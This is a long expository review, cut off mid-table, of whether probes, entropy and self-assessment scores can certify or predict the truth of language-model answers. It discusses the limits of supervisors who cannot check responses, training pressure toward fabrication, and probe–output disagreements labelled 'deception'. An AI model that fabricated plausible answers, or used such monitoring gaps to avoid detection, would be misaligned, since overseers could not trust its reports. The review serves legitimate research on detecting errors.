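A signal that can't distinguish two possible worlds can still carry information about which is more likely. At most, it gives the probability that the answer is true given the signal, P(true | s).

Suppose a company collects 100,000 answers about current officeholders, all with a probe score of 0.97, and finds that 400 are wrong because the office has changed hands. For answers like these, P(true | s) is 99.6%. A rule based only on the score must either accept all 100,000 answers, including the 400 wrong ones, or reject them all.

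A richer signal might do better by dividing the answers into smaller groups. The hidden states might reflect that some officeholders were elderly or near the end of their terms. If 10,000 answers fall into that group and 300 of them are wrong, each has a 97% probability of being true, while the probability for the other 90,000 rises to about 99.9%. The rule can then stop the riskier group and let only 100 errors through, but the signal still can't distinguish those errors from the 89,900 correct answers in their group.

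The strongest possible signal would use everything inside the model. Raimondi and colleagues define a model's "internal truth belief" in a claim as the probability that an ideal calibrated probe would assign with access to all the model's hidden states, attention states and output scores. No real probe is that good, but even the ideal one must assign Marsh's presidency the same probability in both worlds. If both worlds have some chance of occurring, a calibrated probe must assign a probability below 100%.

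Raimondi and colleagues build this limit into their definition of the errors their method targets. They count a text as an "internal hallucination" only if it contains an unsupported claim that the ideal probe would give a low probability. If a model lacks the information to recognise a mistake, the mistake may leave no internal trace for any detector to find. An outdated answer about Marsh would probably be such a mistake.

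The probability also changes with the mix of cases. In a week of elections, for example, answers with the same score of 0.97 might include many more than 400 errors in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who last read the news in the morning has the same memories and the same confidence at 3 pm whether or not Marsh died at 2 pm. If the argument rules out certainty for models, it also rules it out for this person. That conclusion seems acceptable, because the person has no infallible inner sign that the president is alive, and we don't normally expect one. We say that people know who the president is because their sources are good and the fact rarely changes, and if the matter is important they check again. The argument rules out only a guarantee that never fails, and leaves open whether a reliable but fallible answer counts as knowledge.

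### Questions whose answers cannot vary

The argument requires two possible worlds that differ on the answer, and for some questions no such pair exists. Mathematics is the clearest case. The number 391 is 17 × 23, so it is not prime in any possible world. A program can establish this by trying to divide 391 by each whole number from 2 to 19. The program needs only the number itself, so a perfect internal signal is possible here in principle.

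Existing probes may still make mistakes on arithmetic. A probe trained on examples could learn a rough rule that fails on unfamiliar numbers, and some mathematical questions need more computation than a model performs. The obstacle in these cases is training or computation, since the information needed to settle the question is already there. Some questions about mathematics do not belong in this group because their answers vary between worlds. For example, someone may have published a proof of a conjecture in one world and not in another, even though the conjecture is true in both.

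The argument also doesn't apply to some questions about the model itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers in any world where it has the same architecture and weights, and whether the entropy of its next token exceeds 2 bits depends only on the weights and the input. But the number of people who used the model yesterday depends on events outside it, so the number can differ between two worlds with the same weights and input.

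The exemption matters most for support. If a prompt contains all the evidence, and the permitted steps of reasoning are fixed, then the evidence entails the same things in any two worlds with that prompt. For example, Marsh's death doesn't change whether a retrieved document supports the claim that she is president. The two-worlds argument therefore gives no reason to think that an internal signal can't certify support, though it doesn't show that any actual signal does. The argument applies again if the evidence is a set of files the model never received, because the files' contents can differ between worlds while the model's input stays the same.

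### A study that exists in only one world

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) bases a theorem about how a model behaves on a similar pair of worlds. Its example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Yamamoto exists and published the study, so the honest response is to give its conclusion. In world B, neither the researcher nor the study exists, so the honest response is to abstain.

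They describe the model by a policy π(r | q), the probability that it gives response r to query q. The policy depends on the query and not on the world. A policy is "epistemically honest" with error margin ε if it meets two conditions:

- Where the question has a verifiable answer, the policy gives a correct response with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Where it doesn't, the policy abstains with probability at least 1 − ε.

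Theorem 1 holds that no policy can be honest in both worlds if ε is below 0.5. The proof takes only a few steps. Since the policy sees the same query in both worlds, its probabilities are the same in both. Honesty in A requires π(correct | q) ≥ 1 − ε, and honesty in B requires π(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε. Giving the study's conclusion and abstaining are different responses, so one policy must satisfy

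π(correct | q) + π(abstain | q) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

With a margin ε of 0.1, the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.8, but the responses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same contradiction arises whenever ε is below 0.5, because 2(1 − ε) is then greater than 1. At 0.5 it disappears, because a model that answered correctly half the time and abstained half the time would satisfy both conditions.

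This kind of honesty requires more than never giving a false answer. A model that always abstains on the Yamamoto question makes no false claims in either world, but it fails the definition in A, where it should have answered. A certificate has no such requirement, so it can block the response in both worlds and remain valid, even though it rejects a true answer in A.

Mason and Anand's proof doesn't establish their remark that the result holds even if the model uses retrieval or other tools, so long as the supervisor sees only the final text. The proof assumes that the model's response depends only on the query, but a search for the Yamamoto study could return different documents in the two worlds. They later define a "grounded policy", which depends on retrieved documents as well as the query, and accept that it could in principle behave differently in A and B.

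### Supervisors who cannot afford to check

Their second theorem concerns whether training could teach a grounded policy to behave honestly. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but has limited resources for checking them. If those resources are enough to check a response, the supervisor learns whether it is correct. Otherwise, the supervisor sees only the question and the response.

Suppose the supervisor can spend five minutes on each response, but finding out whether Yamamoto's study exists would take two hours. The model responds that the study found faster decay with age, which happens to be right in world A and is made up in world B. The supervisor sees the same question and response in both worlds, so the reward must be the same, perhaps 0.7. Mason and Anand conclude that training would change the model in the same way in both worlds, so the model could not learn to give this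 response in A and abstain in B. They add that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which would push the model towards fabrication.

The point about the reward is sound, but the conclusion about learning goes too far. A grounded policy may receive different documents in A and B. A supervisor could use questions that are easier to check to reward it for abstaining whenever the documents don't mention the relevant study, and it might then do the same for Yamamoto. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the training update depends only on what the supervisor observes about the response and the resulting reward. It shows that a supervisor gets no useful feedback on responses it lacks the resources to check. Mason and Anand also limit the theorem to supervision of systems already in use and leave out retraining for honesty, which is a strange restriction for a result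 about learning.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help. If each judge sees only the previous judge's report, no later judge can recover a distinction the first one missed. This result does not apply to a judge who goes back to the original response or looks for the study.

This limit is weaker than the one in the officeholder case because a larger budget would remove it. Two hours of library work would settle whether Yamamoto's study exists, but studying the model's activations, however well funded, would not reveal whether Marsh died an hour ago.

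### Whether exporting entropy escapes the limit

Mason and Anand propose a "tensor interface" that would supply internal measurements along with the model's text. These include the entropy at each token, the probabilities of the chosen tokens, summaries of the attention patterns, and pointers to any retrieved sources. They argue that the impossibility does not apply to such an interface, and in their experiments entropy identified unreliable answers better than text features did.

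The interface does give a supervisor information that the text alone leaves out. Suppose a model answers two questions equally fluently, but its average entropy is 0.1 bits per token for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. A supervisor who sees only the text may have no way to tell which answer to check, while one who also sees the entropy has a reason to check the second.

However, Theorem 1 still applies to it. Entropy is computed from the model's output probabilities, and the theorem assumes that those probabilities are the same in both worlds. If the entropy of the Yamamoto answer is 0.4 bits per token in world A, it is also 0.4 in world B. Exporting the number lets more people see it, but its value still doesn't depend on whether Yamamoto exists.

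The proposal partly acknowledges this. Mason and Anand say a system escapes Theorem 1 through a separate principle, "State Exteriority", which requires it to consult the state of the world when it answers, through a source such as a curated database or a sensor. This can separate A from B, but only because it brings in information from outside the model. Their experiment doesn't test the principle. They treat it as satisfied because their question set distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, but that distinction came from the researchers and was not part of the models' input.

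Mason and Anand also modelled a way around the argument in a formal specification where a judge can inspect where an answer came from. They acknowledge that they assumed from the start that fabricated answers have a distinguishable origin, so it is unsurprising that the judge can catch them. Whether entropy reveals the origin of real answers is an empirical question, and they say that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text, not whether the text is true.

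### What Karpowicz proves about truth

Karpowicz draws the same worst-case conclusion about truth, but it is not one of the several impossibility theorems in his paper.

An answer's cost J depends on T(q), the set of claims that an outside party has labelled true. In a comment after Theorem 8, Karpowicz observes that "no internal statistic reads" T(q) and infers that no internal quantity can certify that an answer is true in the worst case. He gives no separate proof of this, and his definition of T assumes that truth is external.

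The inference also needs another step, because a signal can match a set of labels without being computed from them. A program that identifies primes by testing for divisors always agrees with a table of primes, even though it doesn't use the table. In Karpowicz's notation, T depends only on the question, so each question has a single fixed set of correct labels. The notation does not rule out an internal signal that matches those labels on every question, whether through good training or luck.

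The missing step is to let the truth depend on the world, writing T(q, w) instead of T(q). For the question about the president, T(q, w) contains "Marsh is president" in one world and the vice-president's name in the other. The answer's cost therefore differs between the worlds while every internal signal stays the same. Karpowicz's conclusion follows for questions whose answers can vary in this way, but it rests on the two-worlds argument rather than on his theorems.

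### What his impossibility theorems are about

Karpowicz's theorems are about how a model combines the contributions of its components, which is a different problem. In Theorem 6 he treats attention heads and other components as bidders in an auction, each with some private knowledge. He sets four goals: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the charges and credits for their contributions add up to zero, every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part, and the final answer is the best available. Under the theorem's assumptions, these goals conflict when the components "contest" a fact, meaning that all of them hold it and each one's report affects the value of the others'.

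His example is a medical question for which several attention heads encode the same warning about a drug. The difficulty is in dividing credit for the warning among the heads, so the theorem doesn't imply that the warning or the answer is false.

Theorem 8 covers components whose probabilities the model averages. Suppose two components with equal weight give the next token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Karpowicz assigns each component a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that occurred. The losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, and its loss is 0.693. The difference, 0.511, is the amount by which the account fails to balance. It is positive whenever components disagree about the probability of the token that occurred, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the resulting sentence is true.

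Theorem 9 applies a similar account to a simplified transformer, in which the components' scores are added together before softmax turns them into probabilities. Karpowicz calls each contribution a channel. For each channel, he exponentiates its scores for all the tokens, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. He then adds these logarithms together and subtracts the same quantity for the combined scores:

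Γ = log Z₁ + log Z₂ + … − log Z

Here Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the channels' sums of exponentials, and Z is the sum for the combined scores. The gap Γ is positive whenever there are at least two channels and two possible tokens.

The toy model that continues "The quick brown" has four channels: the original token, the two attention heads and the feed-forward step. Their logarithms are about 2.044, 2.249, 1.920 and 1.807, which add up to 8.020. The logarithm for the combined scores is 2.458, so the gap is 5.563 when calculated from the unrounded values.

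The size of the gap depends on how we divide the model into channels. If we treat the two attention heads as a single channel, their combined logarithm is 2.333 and the gap falls from 5.563 to 3.726. The model still performs the same computation, and "fox" still has a probability of 31.6%. Karpowicz therefore describes the gap as a result of how the model is divided and warns against using it to judge whether an answer is true or supported. Disagreement between the four original channels accounts for only 0.295 of the 5.563. The other 5.268 depends on the number of channels and how widely the final probabilities are spread, and it would remain even if all the channels agreed.

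The gap also does not depend on which word actually comes next. The familiar sentence continues with "fox", so the model's top choice is correct. If the prompt had come from a story about a quick brown dog, that choice would have been wrong, but the probability of "fox" would still have been 31.6% and the gap 5.563.

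## How well internal signals predict whether an answer is correct

A signal that can't certify an answer may still predict whether it is right. Since 2022, experiments have repeatedly found that models compute useful information about whether their own answers are correct. In the best results, a signal scores a correct answer above a wrong one more than 90% of the time. Those signals were trained and tested on the same kind of question, and they often perform much worse on other kinds.

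### Models that grade their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models from Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely.

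In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", the model judged its own proposed answers to open-ended questions, and the probability it gave the token "True" was used as the score, called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers scoring above 50% were correct much more often than the model's answers overall. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

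Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the model learned to output about 67% for that question. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The AUROCs for the largest model show how well it carried over to other tasks:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
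|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The last row is the best test of transfer, since neither version was trained on school maths. More varied training helped, but the signal was still much weaker on school maths than on familiar tasks. Calibration transferred even less well. The version trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly all the last-word questions, including those the model could answer.

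P(IK) also changed appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document, although the researchers had trained it on questions alone. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%. However, misleading hints for maths problems partly distorted the estimates.

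### Reading correctness from hidden states

P(IK) required changing the model's weights. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a separate probe on the hidden states of unmodified models. The probe was a small neural network that read five layers of two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic. But statements about different topics can still share a style. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this type of probe on altered versions of statements and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

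Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, had already found a way to train a probe without any labels. They turn each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Since only one of them can be right, the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that a truth probe gives them should add up to 1. Training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss is large when the two probabilities don't add up to about 1, and the second is large when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. According to Mahaut and colleagues, this method does only slightly worse than probes trained with labels.

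Properties other than truth could also satisfy the formula. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the word "Yes" or "No", so the method first removes that difference. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference may be something other than the model's knowledge. If every prompt included a professor's opinion, for example, the probe might learn to detect agreement with the professor.

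Marks and Tegmark's work on truth directions (2023) encouraged the idea that a model represents truth in one general way. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using answers that four open models wrote freely on ten datasets. They first found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In a long sentence about Connecticut's capital, the important token is the last one in "Hartford", but many earlier probes read the last token of the whole text. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, reading the exact answer instead of the text's last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best signal based on the model's output scores reached 0.75.

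The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8b-instruct, at 0.83 against 0.79. Linear probes reached 0.92 to 0.95 for both models on maths problems and on a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal, because the researchers scored a probe that ranked answers backwards as if it had ranked them forwards, so no result could fall below 0.5. A fairer measure is how much a probe improves on the AUROC of the model's output scores alone. By that measure, the probes had little advantage except when they were trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. The researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness. A probe trained on trivia therefore may not catch errors in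 medical answers.

In their *LLM Microscope* experiments, Liu and colleagues used a model's activations at the first token of its answer to predict whether the answer was correct, with about 75% accuracy. Calling every answer correct would have been about 70% accurate for Llama 3 8B, which got about that share of the test questions right. Classifiers trained on hidden states reached 76%, and the model's stated confidence in its answer did slightly better, at 79%.

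For Llama 2 13B, by contrast, stated confidence reached only 60%, compared with a baseline of 59%, while a classifier using the model's internal token probabilities reached 78%. These probabilities come from applying the model's final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives what the model would have output if it had stopped there. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same method had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.94 across six models, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for stated confidence in a given answer.

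Mahaut and colleagues compared types of signal on eight open models, using about 13,600 statements and 2,800 questions. Trained probes were the most reliable. For models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence and agreement between samples were reasonable alternatives.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions might only be detecting which questions are hard. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. It pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and measures knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

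The study used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, which companies made certain products, musicians' record labels and who wrote certain books. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. It compared a linear probe with P(True) and with two measures of the probability of the answer's text. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in more pairs than the other methods did. Its score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Google's Gemma.

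One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and every wrong answer lower, so it ranked all eight pairs correctly.

This counts as perfect knowledge of the fact under Gekhman and colleagues' definition. Yet a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers. A cut-off low enough to accept "Volvo", which scored 0.08, would probably also accept many wrong answers to other questions. Certifying answers requires one standard for all questions, which is harder to set than ranking the answers to a single question.

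For 9% of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had inserted these correct answers themselves, but they trained the probe only on answers the model had generated, so the probe had no obvious opportunity to learn to favour inserted ones. This is good evidence that a model can contain information that hardly affects what it says.

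Using that information to choose correct answers is harder. The models' standard answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of questions, so when a correct answer was available, the probe picked one only slightly more than half the time. Orgad and colleagues found larger gains when they used their probe to choose among 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, mainly on questions where the model showed no consistent preference for the correct answer.

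### Why probes and answers disagree

It is tempting to describe such a model as knowing the truth and saying something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations. They compared linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers each, and described three kinds of disagreement:

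- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers use quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

Most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the model was unsure. "Deception" was common in only one of the three datasets, a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. GPT-J's accuracy on those claims was 50.4%, no better than guessing, while the probe's was 71.0%. The researchers suspected that a better prompt would have changed this result substantially, in which case some of the apparent deception was due to the prompt.

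A model's answers and a probe of its internal states can do well on different questions, so combining them can be more accurate than using either alone. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, while a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate.

The probes also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, which the models lacked. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the crowdworkers' claims, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on the third dataset. Part of the gap between the probes and the models' answers therefore comes from the probes' extra training.

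Later work confirms that probes and outputs also disagree in newer models, but it complicates the explanation. Liu, Casper and colleagues attributed much of the probes' success to better calibration. Rescaling a score to calibrate it doesn't change the order of the answers, so better calibration can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, which depend only on that order. Their Volvo example looks more like "deception" than confabulation, since the model strongly favoured "BMW" and the probe scored that answer at just 0.024. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Orgad and colleagues sorted their cases into the three categories, so it is unclear how common each one is in newer models. A disagreement still doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding the truth, which was the main lesson of the 2023 study.

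### Comparing the same claim under two framings

Probes need access to hidden states, and most need labels. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, proposed a signal that requires neither. They give the model a description of factual statements and measure how likely it is to produce a particular claim next. They then repeat the measurement with a description of non-factual statements and subtract:

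E = log q(claim | factual) − log q(claim | non-factual)

Here q is the model's probability for the claim, adjusted for the claim's length. A logistic function converts E into a probability that the claim is true. If the average log-probability per token is −2.0 under the factual framing and −2.3 under the non-factual one, then E is 0.3 and the claim gets a probability of 57%, assuming that true and false claims are equally common. Srey and colleagues average the result over five pairs of descriptions.

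The subtraction addresses a weakness of ordinary sequence probability. A true claim with a rare name in it may have a low probability just because the name is rare. But the name is rare under both framings, so most of its effect should cancel out. Srey and colleagues prove that, if the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same mean and variance σ², and the assumed share of true claims is right, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

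(σ / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The theorem doesn't say how strongly real errors correlate.

The test set contained 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. In English, the new method had an AUROC of 0.778, the highest of the ten methods compared. A version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" came second at 0.744. Averaged over all eight languages, the two methods were nearly tied at 0.689 and 0.694. The new method was better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.115 against 0.206.

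A well-calibrated signal didn't always distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In Hindi, the calibration error was 0.060, much better than the 0.158 in English, but the AUROC was 0.581, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What a signal is worth to someone with limited time

People usually use these signals to decide which answers to check. Mason and Anand measured how much entropy helps. They put 200 questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 800 responses. Half the questions had known answers. The rest asked about things such as invented people, fictional diseases, future events or nonexistent papers, so the right response was to abstain.

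Entropy separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 0.757. This AUROC doesn't measure how well entropy separates correct answers from wrong ones, because a model could respond correctly to an unanswerable question by abstaining. Mason and Anand are inconsistent about whether fabricated responses have higher or lower entropy than factual ones. In one figure caption they describe plausible fabrications as high in entropy, but in another they report lower entropy for fabricated responses. Anyone who adopts the method would have to check which is true for their own questions.

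The table of checking budgets is more directly useful. It shows the share of all responses that are correct after a checker examines 10%, 20% or 30% of them and replaces any fabrications with an abstention. The rows for random and perfect selection are calculated from the 75.8% baseline, assuming that checking a wrong response always corrects it.

| How the checker selects responses | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
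|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a look-up for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly (calculated) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

A checker with time to review 80 of the 800 responses would find about 47 wrong ones by using entropy to choose them, compared with about 19 by choosing at random. Entropy also takes almost no computation. Its advantage over response length is smaller, at 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Mason and Anand also made length less useful as a predictor by matching the lengths of correct and incorrect responses within each category of question.

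By the same figures, entropy falls far short of certifying that an answer is correct. With a 30% checking budget, 9.8% of all responses are still wrong after checking. On the same assumption about checks, all of these errors are among the 560 unchecked responses, so about one in seven of those is wrong.

Entropy ranked responses backwards on citations, where it was lower for invented references than for real ones. A model can produce a surname, "et al." and a year very fluently, which kept entropy low for invented references, while real ones perhaps had higher entropy because they require specific details. The look-up in the table handles these cases by using information from outside the model to check whether the cited source exists.

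Stated confidence did worse still, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. This pattern probably depends on Mason and Anand's questions, many of which they designed to provoke fabrication. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.64 and 0.72 on those questions, but would make predictions worse on ordinary ones. On trivia in the *LLM Microscope* experiments, confidence in a given answer had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.78 without reversal.

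### Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

People seem to have privileged access to their own minds. They can usually tell what they remember without asking anyone else, but it is less clear whether language models have a similar advantage. P(IK) might measure what a particular model can recall, or only how obscure a question is, which another model could judge as well.

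Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. On average, each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it got right, but the difference was only 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B.

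A second test compared predictors of each model's successes, trained starting from either A's weights or B's. For B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 when starting from A. For A's successes, both starting points gave 0.863. If either model has privileged access to whether its own answers are correct, that access adds very little here to what a similar model can predict.

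Mason and Anand's results also suggest that much of the signal comes from the question. Across their four models, the rank correlation between two models' entropies averaged 0.762, so a question that produced high entropy in one model usually did in the others. They present this as evidence that entropy works across models. It also means that one model's entropy can indicate which questions another is likely to get wrong. The correlation fell to 0.36 in a more varied group of models, although for that group they had access to only the five most probable tokens at each step.

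Because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain their results. But they didn't test whether a probe on a different model would have ranked the answers equally well, so their results don't establish privileged access either.

A model may even be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge answers from smaller models more easily. Smaller models' mistakes are probably more obvious, while a model already finds its own mistakes plausible. If access to a model's own activations adds little, outsiders could use an open model of similar ability to predict many of a closed commercial model's errors.

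### Larger and more recent models

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 60 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. Mason and Anand tested entropy on five more models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. The AUROCs for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, so the signal doesn't disappear in large models.

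For closed models, the evidence mostly concerns their stated confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, and found that the models' stated confidence was systematically too high. The calibration error was 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims and 39.4 points for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require combining several facts.

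Wang and colleagues reduced these errors with a score that has two parts. The first is the gap between the probabilities of a "true" and a "false" verdict. For the second, they prompt the model to explain the claim assuming it is true, then assuming it is false, and use a second model to measure how much the explanations contradict each other. A model that has reliably learned that Canberra is Australia's capital should mention Canberra under either assumption. The combined score cut the two calibration errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points, a clear improvement. But a score that is typically off by about 13 points or more still can't be read as a probability.

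GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer among the strongest models, and there are reasons to think newer ones could do better or worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size in almost all cases, but that training on human preferences made a model badly overconfident. They largely fixed this by dividing the model's output scores by 2.5 before applying softmax, which turns a probability of 95% on a two-way choice into 76%. The same correction worked on three tests, so the preference training had distorted the information without destroying it. They warned that such a simple correction might not be enough after more intensive training.

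Outsiders have limited ways to test how well internal signals predict correctness in the most advanced models. Mason and Anand note that early commercial systems supplied token probabilities, but the most advanced ones now typically supply only text. Developers can still measure entropy and train probes on these models, but their customers can't.

Entropy could also become less useful as models get better at abstaining. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions may produce "I don't know" with very low entropy, just as it does a familiar fact. Mason and Anand point out that entropy can't be used to distinguish these two responses. A cut-off that worked on an older model, which gave made-up, high-entropy answers to the same questions, would need testing again on the new one.

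## What the signals respond to: recall, association and plausibility

A probe that separates true answers from false ones uses some property of the hidden states that differs between the two groups. That property could be truth, but it could also be how familiar the subject is, how strongly the model links the answer to the subject, or how ordinary the sentence sounds. All of these usually accompany truth, so a probe that detected any one of them would get a good AUROC. It would fail on answers where that property doesn't match truth, such as a false answer about a famous person that fits everything else the model has learned about them.

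### Right and wrong answers from the same association

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu" has recalled a fact. If it continues with "Chicago", the answer is wrong but not arbitrary, because the model has learned to link Obama with Chicago from the many texts that mention both. If the sentence is instead about Brenda Johnston, whom the model has learned nothing about, it may continue with "Portland", which has no particular link to her name.

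Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use examples like these to distinguish three kinds of answer. "Honolulu" is a factual association, "Chicago" is an associated hallucination and "Portland" is an unassociated hallucination. They suspected that a model produces "Honolulu" and "Chicago" in much the same way, which would make the two hard to tell apart by the model's internal signals. As an example of the Chicago link leading to a correct answer, they say that Obama studied there. He in fact taught law in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so their example is itself an associated error.

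The experiment used 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Each question was a sentence to complete, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The researchers ran the questions through two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and compared the answers with the database.

To sort the wrong answers, they ran the model again while blocking attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the original set of probabilities, q is the set after blocking, and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

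JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when nothing changes and 1 bit when the two sets don't overlap. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 80% with Obama's name visible and 10% with it blocked, and a single alternative has the remaining probability. The divergence is then 0.40 bits. If "Portland" goes from 6% to 5% when Brenda Johnston's name is blocked, the divergence is below 0.001 bits.

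Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers and unassociated if it is below. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's totals were similar.

When a model recalls a fact, its early layers build up information about the subject, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Associated errors went through the same steps. In LLaMA, the hidden states for the person's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in some of the middle layers. By layer 25, the last token's hidden states varied widely from question to question for correct answers and associated errors. For unassociated errors they still resembled each other, because little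 information about the person had reached that token. Entropy was low for correct answers and associated errors but high for unassociated errors.

Some of this similarity comes from the sorting. The researchers chose the dividing line, and it selects errors that depend on the person's name even more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers presumably fall below it. A lower line would move errors from the unassociated group to the associated one, and would probably change the results for both. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting partly explains their findings about attention. But they saw the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which played no part in the sorting.

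### Which errors the detectors catch

Next they tested how well various signals separate correct answers from each kind of error. For each kind they trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
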